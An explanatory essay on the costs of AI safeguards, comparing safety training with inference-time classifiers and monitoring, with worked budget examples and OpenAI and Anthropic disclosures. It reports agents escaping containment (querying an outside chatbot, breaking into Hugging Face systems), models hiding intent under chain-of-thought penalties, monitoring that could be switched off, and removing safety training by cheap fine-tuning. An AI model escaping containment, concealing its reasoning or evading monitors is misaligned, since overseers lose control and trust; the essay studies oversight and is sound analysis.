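OpenAI has documented the timing of one repair, though the repair was to its containment rather than to a model or classifier. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that on September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking 3 minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after 2.5 hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.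 Because the repair took 11 days, the main cost was probably the delay to research.

An inference-time safeguard also protects only the traffic it runs on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a classifier catches 95% of attacks in the traffic it screens but screens only 90% of traffic, it catches 85.5% of attacks overall, and fewer if attackers can find the unscreened part. Safety training changes the weights themselves, so it applies wherever the model runs, unless the developer also runs a version without it.

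### Who can change the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's classifier. Outsiders can also remove the safety training. EnchTable did this by fine-tuning a safe model on harmful answers. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 1,000 such examples of 500 tokens each would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which costs 24 cents at the training price used earlier. Some models may need more examples, but computation is unlikely to be the obstacle.

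For open-weight models, the developer should count a classifier's benefits only on its own service. Safety training still protects people who use the published model unmodified, but it does little against someone willing to retrain it.

Customers of a closed model have the opposite problem, because many of them can't change the weights at all. OpenAI used to let its customers fine-tune some of its models through a self-serve platform, and it is now closing that platform in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page listing the products it is retiring, gives these dates:

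| Date | Who can no longer start fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never used it |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can use a model they have fine-tuned only until OpenAI retires its base model, which limits how long they can spread the training cost. One version of GPT-4.1 nano has the date April 14, 2025 in its name, and OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned copies, so a customer had at most 557 days. With the previous section's break-even volume of 69 million queries, training would have paid off only for a customer averaging more than about 124,000 queries a day.

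There are exceptions. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) announced on Microsoft's blog that current customers could keep training those two OpenAI models through Microsoft. A company can also switch to an open-weight model. But a company that stays with a closed model it can't fine-tune can use only inference-time methods, however high its volume.

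*Safety Game* offers such customers a method that needs only the model's outputs. It considers several candidate answers, chooses the most helpful mix that keeps the estimated risk below a limit, and returns a safe default if nothing qualifies. With the same risk estimates, it keeps some useful answers that a pass-or-fail filter would reject. The customer pays the provider's profit margin on the extra candidates, so each use costs more than it would cost the provider.

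### Two safeguards that fail independently

A second safeguard is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose that safety training and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and that an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. (In a cascade, by contrast, an attack needs to fool only the first stage.) If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that get past both is

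m₁ · m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

The next table applies this to 10,000 attacks. The model's safety training is already in place, and the classifier costs $9,000.

| Correlation | Attacks that get past both | Additional attacks the classifier stops | Cost per additional attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | $10 |
| 0.3 | 370 | 630 | $14 |
| 0.6 | 640 | 360 | $25 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | No benefit |

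On an unprotected model, the same classifier would stop 9,000 attacks at $1 each. A study that tested the classifier alone would make it look at least ten times as cost-effective as it is for a laboratory that has already trained its model. If the laboratory will pay at most $20 per attack stopped, it should buy the classifier at a correlation of 0.3 but not at 0.6.

Anthropic's probe and separate classifier make different mistakes, but both are inference-time methods, so this doesn't show how often safety training and a classifier fail on the same attack. The failures of safety training and a classifier may also become more correlated over time, because attackers look for prompts that beat the whole system.

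False refusals also add up. If two safeguards each refuse a different 0.3% of harmless requests, together they refuse about 0.6%. Two safeguards that rarely fail on the same attack can still be a poor use of money if each annoys a different group of users.

### Dividing a budget between them

A laboratory that wants both kinds of safeguard must decide how much to spend on each. The standard rule in economics is to move money toward the one that removes more harm per additional dollar, until an additional dollar spent on either would remove the same amount.

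As an example, suppose that x thousand dollars of training-time work and y thousand dollars of inference-time work leave this share of the original harm:

H = 1 / [ (1 + x/10) · (1 + y/40) ]

Each additional dollar spent on a safeguard helps less than the one before, and the two safeguards fail independently. Let x and y be the amounts spent on the two safeguards, in thousands of dollars. The best split makes the slopes ∂H/∂x and ∂H/∂y equal, which gives 10 + x = 40 + y. With a budget of $100,000, x is $65,000 and y is $35,000.

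| Training-time | Inference-time | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | 9.1% |
| $65,000 | $35,000 | 7.1% |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 7.4% |
| $0 | $100,000 | 28.6% |

If the laboratory can fund only one kind of work, training is the better choice, but if it can fund both, spending everything on training is a mistake. After $100,000 of training, another $1,000 of training would reduce harm by about 0.08 percentage points, while the first $1,000 of inference-time work would reduce it by about 0.22. An even split does nearly as well as the best split, so the laboratory doesn't need very precise estimates.

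In this example, growth in traffic strongly favors training only if the safety budget doesn't grow too. With ten times as many queries, inference-time protection costs ten times as much for the same effect, so the 40 in the formula becomes 400. If the budget stays at $100,000, all of it should go to training. But harm also grows about tenfold, which would justify a larger budget. With $1 million, the best split is $695,000 for training and $305,000 for inference-time protection, or about 70% for training instead of 65%.

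The rule divides a budget but doesn't set its size. To do that, a laboratory would keep spending until the last dollar prevents only a dollar's worth of harm. The size of the budget therefore depends on whether the laboratory counts harm to other people.

The rule is also less reliable when the safeguards interact. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, and according to 日本時事新聞 it considers a model that writes out its intention to cheat easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Training that keeps such reasoning readable makes each dollar of monitoring more useful, but other training can make it less useful. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes OpenAI's 2025 finding that penalizing a model for bad thoughts "can cause a model to hide its intent". A laboratory that judged this training only by the misbehavior it could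 still see would overestimate the benefit.

Overlap between safeguards also makes it difficult to measure each one's contribution. If two safeguards stop the same attacks, removing either one alone lets no more attacks through. A laboratory might conclude that both are worthless and remove them together, which would let all those attacks through. It therefore has to test the combinations it might use.

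Finally, some safeguards can't be bought in small increments. Half the money for a classifier may buy no protection, so a laboratory that considers only small budget changes would miss a large one that was worthwhile. Laboratories can instead compare a few complete packages, as with the incremental ratios described earlier.

### Margins, teams and competitors

A company's accounting can favor one kind of safeguard over another that costs the same. A laboratory that has $100 million in revenue and spends $40 million on serving its models has a gross margin of 60%. A safeguard that adds $5 million to serving costs lowers that margin to 55%. If the laboratory instead spends the $5 million on safety training and records it as research, the gross margin stays at 60%, although profit after all expenses is the same in both cases. Investors watch gross margins closely, so managers may prefer the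 training. No published evidence shows that this has decided a laboratory's choice of safeguard.

Separate budgets could also distort the choice. If one team pays for training and another for serving, the training team has little reason to care whether its method makes answers longer. In the frontier laboratory's case, 50 additional tokens per answer cost $6 million. A training team might save $1 million by choosing a method with that side effect, and the company would lose a net $5 million. Charging the training team for the expected increase in serving costs would remove the incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how they divide these budgets, so this too is an inference.

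Competition is better documented, at least in companies' own statements. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals, and says its own pause in training hurt its competitive position. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, since it was proposing rules that would also bind its competitors. Competitive pressure should depend on the size of the overhead. A rival gains little room to cut prices by skipping a safeguard with 1% overhead, but avoids most of its computing costs by skipping best-of-8.

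OpenAI has not passed all such costs on to customers. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson told The Register the new monitoring of OpenAI's research models would not raise prices. The cost therefore falls on the company's research budget, where customers can't see it and competitors can't easily undercut it.

The pause also had an opportunity cost. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its unreleased Astra model into more secure environments after tests suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If the total number of GPUs stayed the same, Astra-class models had about 23% of them beforehand. Much of the computing power went to other work, so counting all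 of Astra's lost GPU time as a cost of safety would overstate that cost. The actual cost was the difference in value between the work OpenAI delayed and the work it did instead.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years. In May 2024, both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share.

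The pledge was also ambiguous. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in 2023 and doubled it every year. The pledge could have meant a fifth of the original capacity in each of the four years, which would be 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. It could also have meant a fifth of one year's capacity spread over the four years, which would be 5% in the first year and 0.6% in the fourth. On either reading, the pledge covered long-term research, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI divides its spending between safety training and safeguards for released products.

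A different 20% figure, for the overhead of monitoring models, appeared in August 2026. The month before, OpenAI models under test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads.

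Monitoring adds a fifth to the computing that OpenAI monitors, which is much smaller than its total computing, so Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" overstates the addition. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. If the share were 10%, monitoring would add 2% to the total, and if it were 50%, monitoring would add 10%.

Even within a monitored training run, the overhead can be well below 20%. By the count used earlier, reinforcement learning takes about 10 FLOPs per parameter per token, and only 2 of those go to generating answers. A 20% overhead on generation therefore adds 4% to the run's FLOPs. The increase in chip time would be larger, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.

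This monitoring also blurs the division between the two kinds of method, because it is an inference-time safeguard that OpenAI pays for before release. A budget that counted all spending before release as training would misclassify it.

In the same announcement, OpenAI describes more safety training, such as improving reward models and teaching models to be honest about their actions. It gives no cost for this, perhaps because the work is part of ordinary training and hard to separate.

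OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains which safeguards the company relies on at each stage. 日本時事新聞 summarizes them as follows, where alignment means making the model itself behave as its developers intend:

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
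| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI states that alignment alone is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm during research. It therefore monitors every use of its frontier models in research and by staff, and relies more on alignment after release, when the number of users is much larger. This order makes sense because safety training can't protect a laboratory from a model that hasn't finished that training. OpenAI's statement shows its priorities but not how much it spends on each method. Containment is neither a training-time nor an inference-time method, and OpenAI says only that its stricter security requirements caused "great cost and delays".

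### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has published the overhead of its classifiers but not their cost in dollars. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses catastrophic harm from its models, describes how it monitors their use inside the company. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), about half of the tokens from AI agents passed through a monitor that reads both prompts and answers. After automatic filtering, researchers received about 50 records a week to review. If each took two hours, the reviewers' time would cost about $520,000 a year, a small sum for a frontier laboratory.

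The monitoring did not cover all use of agents, and there were simple ways to turn it off. Anthropic left the details out of the public version of the report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has since extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. Examples in the withheld material led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied only on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review,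 though it removed nothing.

An outsider who compared monitoring costs using only the public report would therefore have overestimated what Anthropic's spending bought. More access doesn't always solve this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers.

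System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, give results of safety and capability tests. These results help readers compare methods at the same level of safety, but the cards don't itemize the cost of reaching them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its total spending on safety, the share that goes to safety training, or the dollar cost of its safeguards per million queries. Without those figures, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether an extra dollar would prevent more harm in training or at inference.
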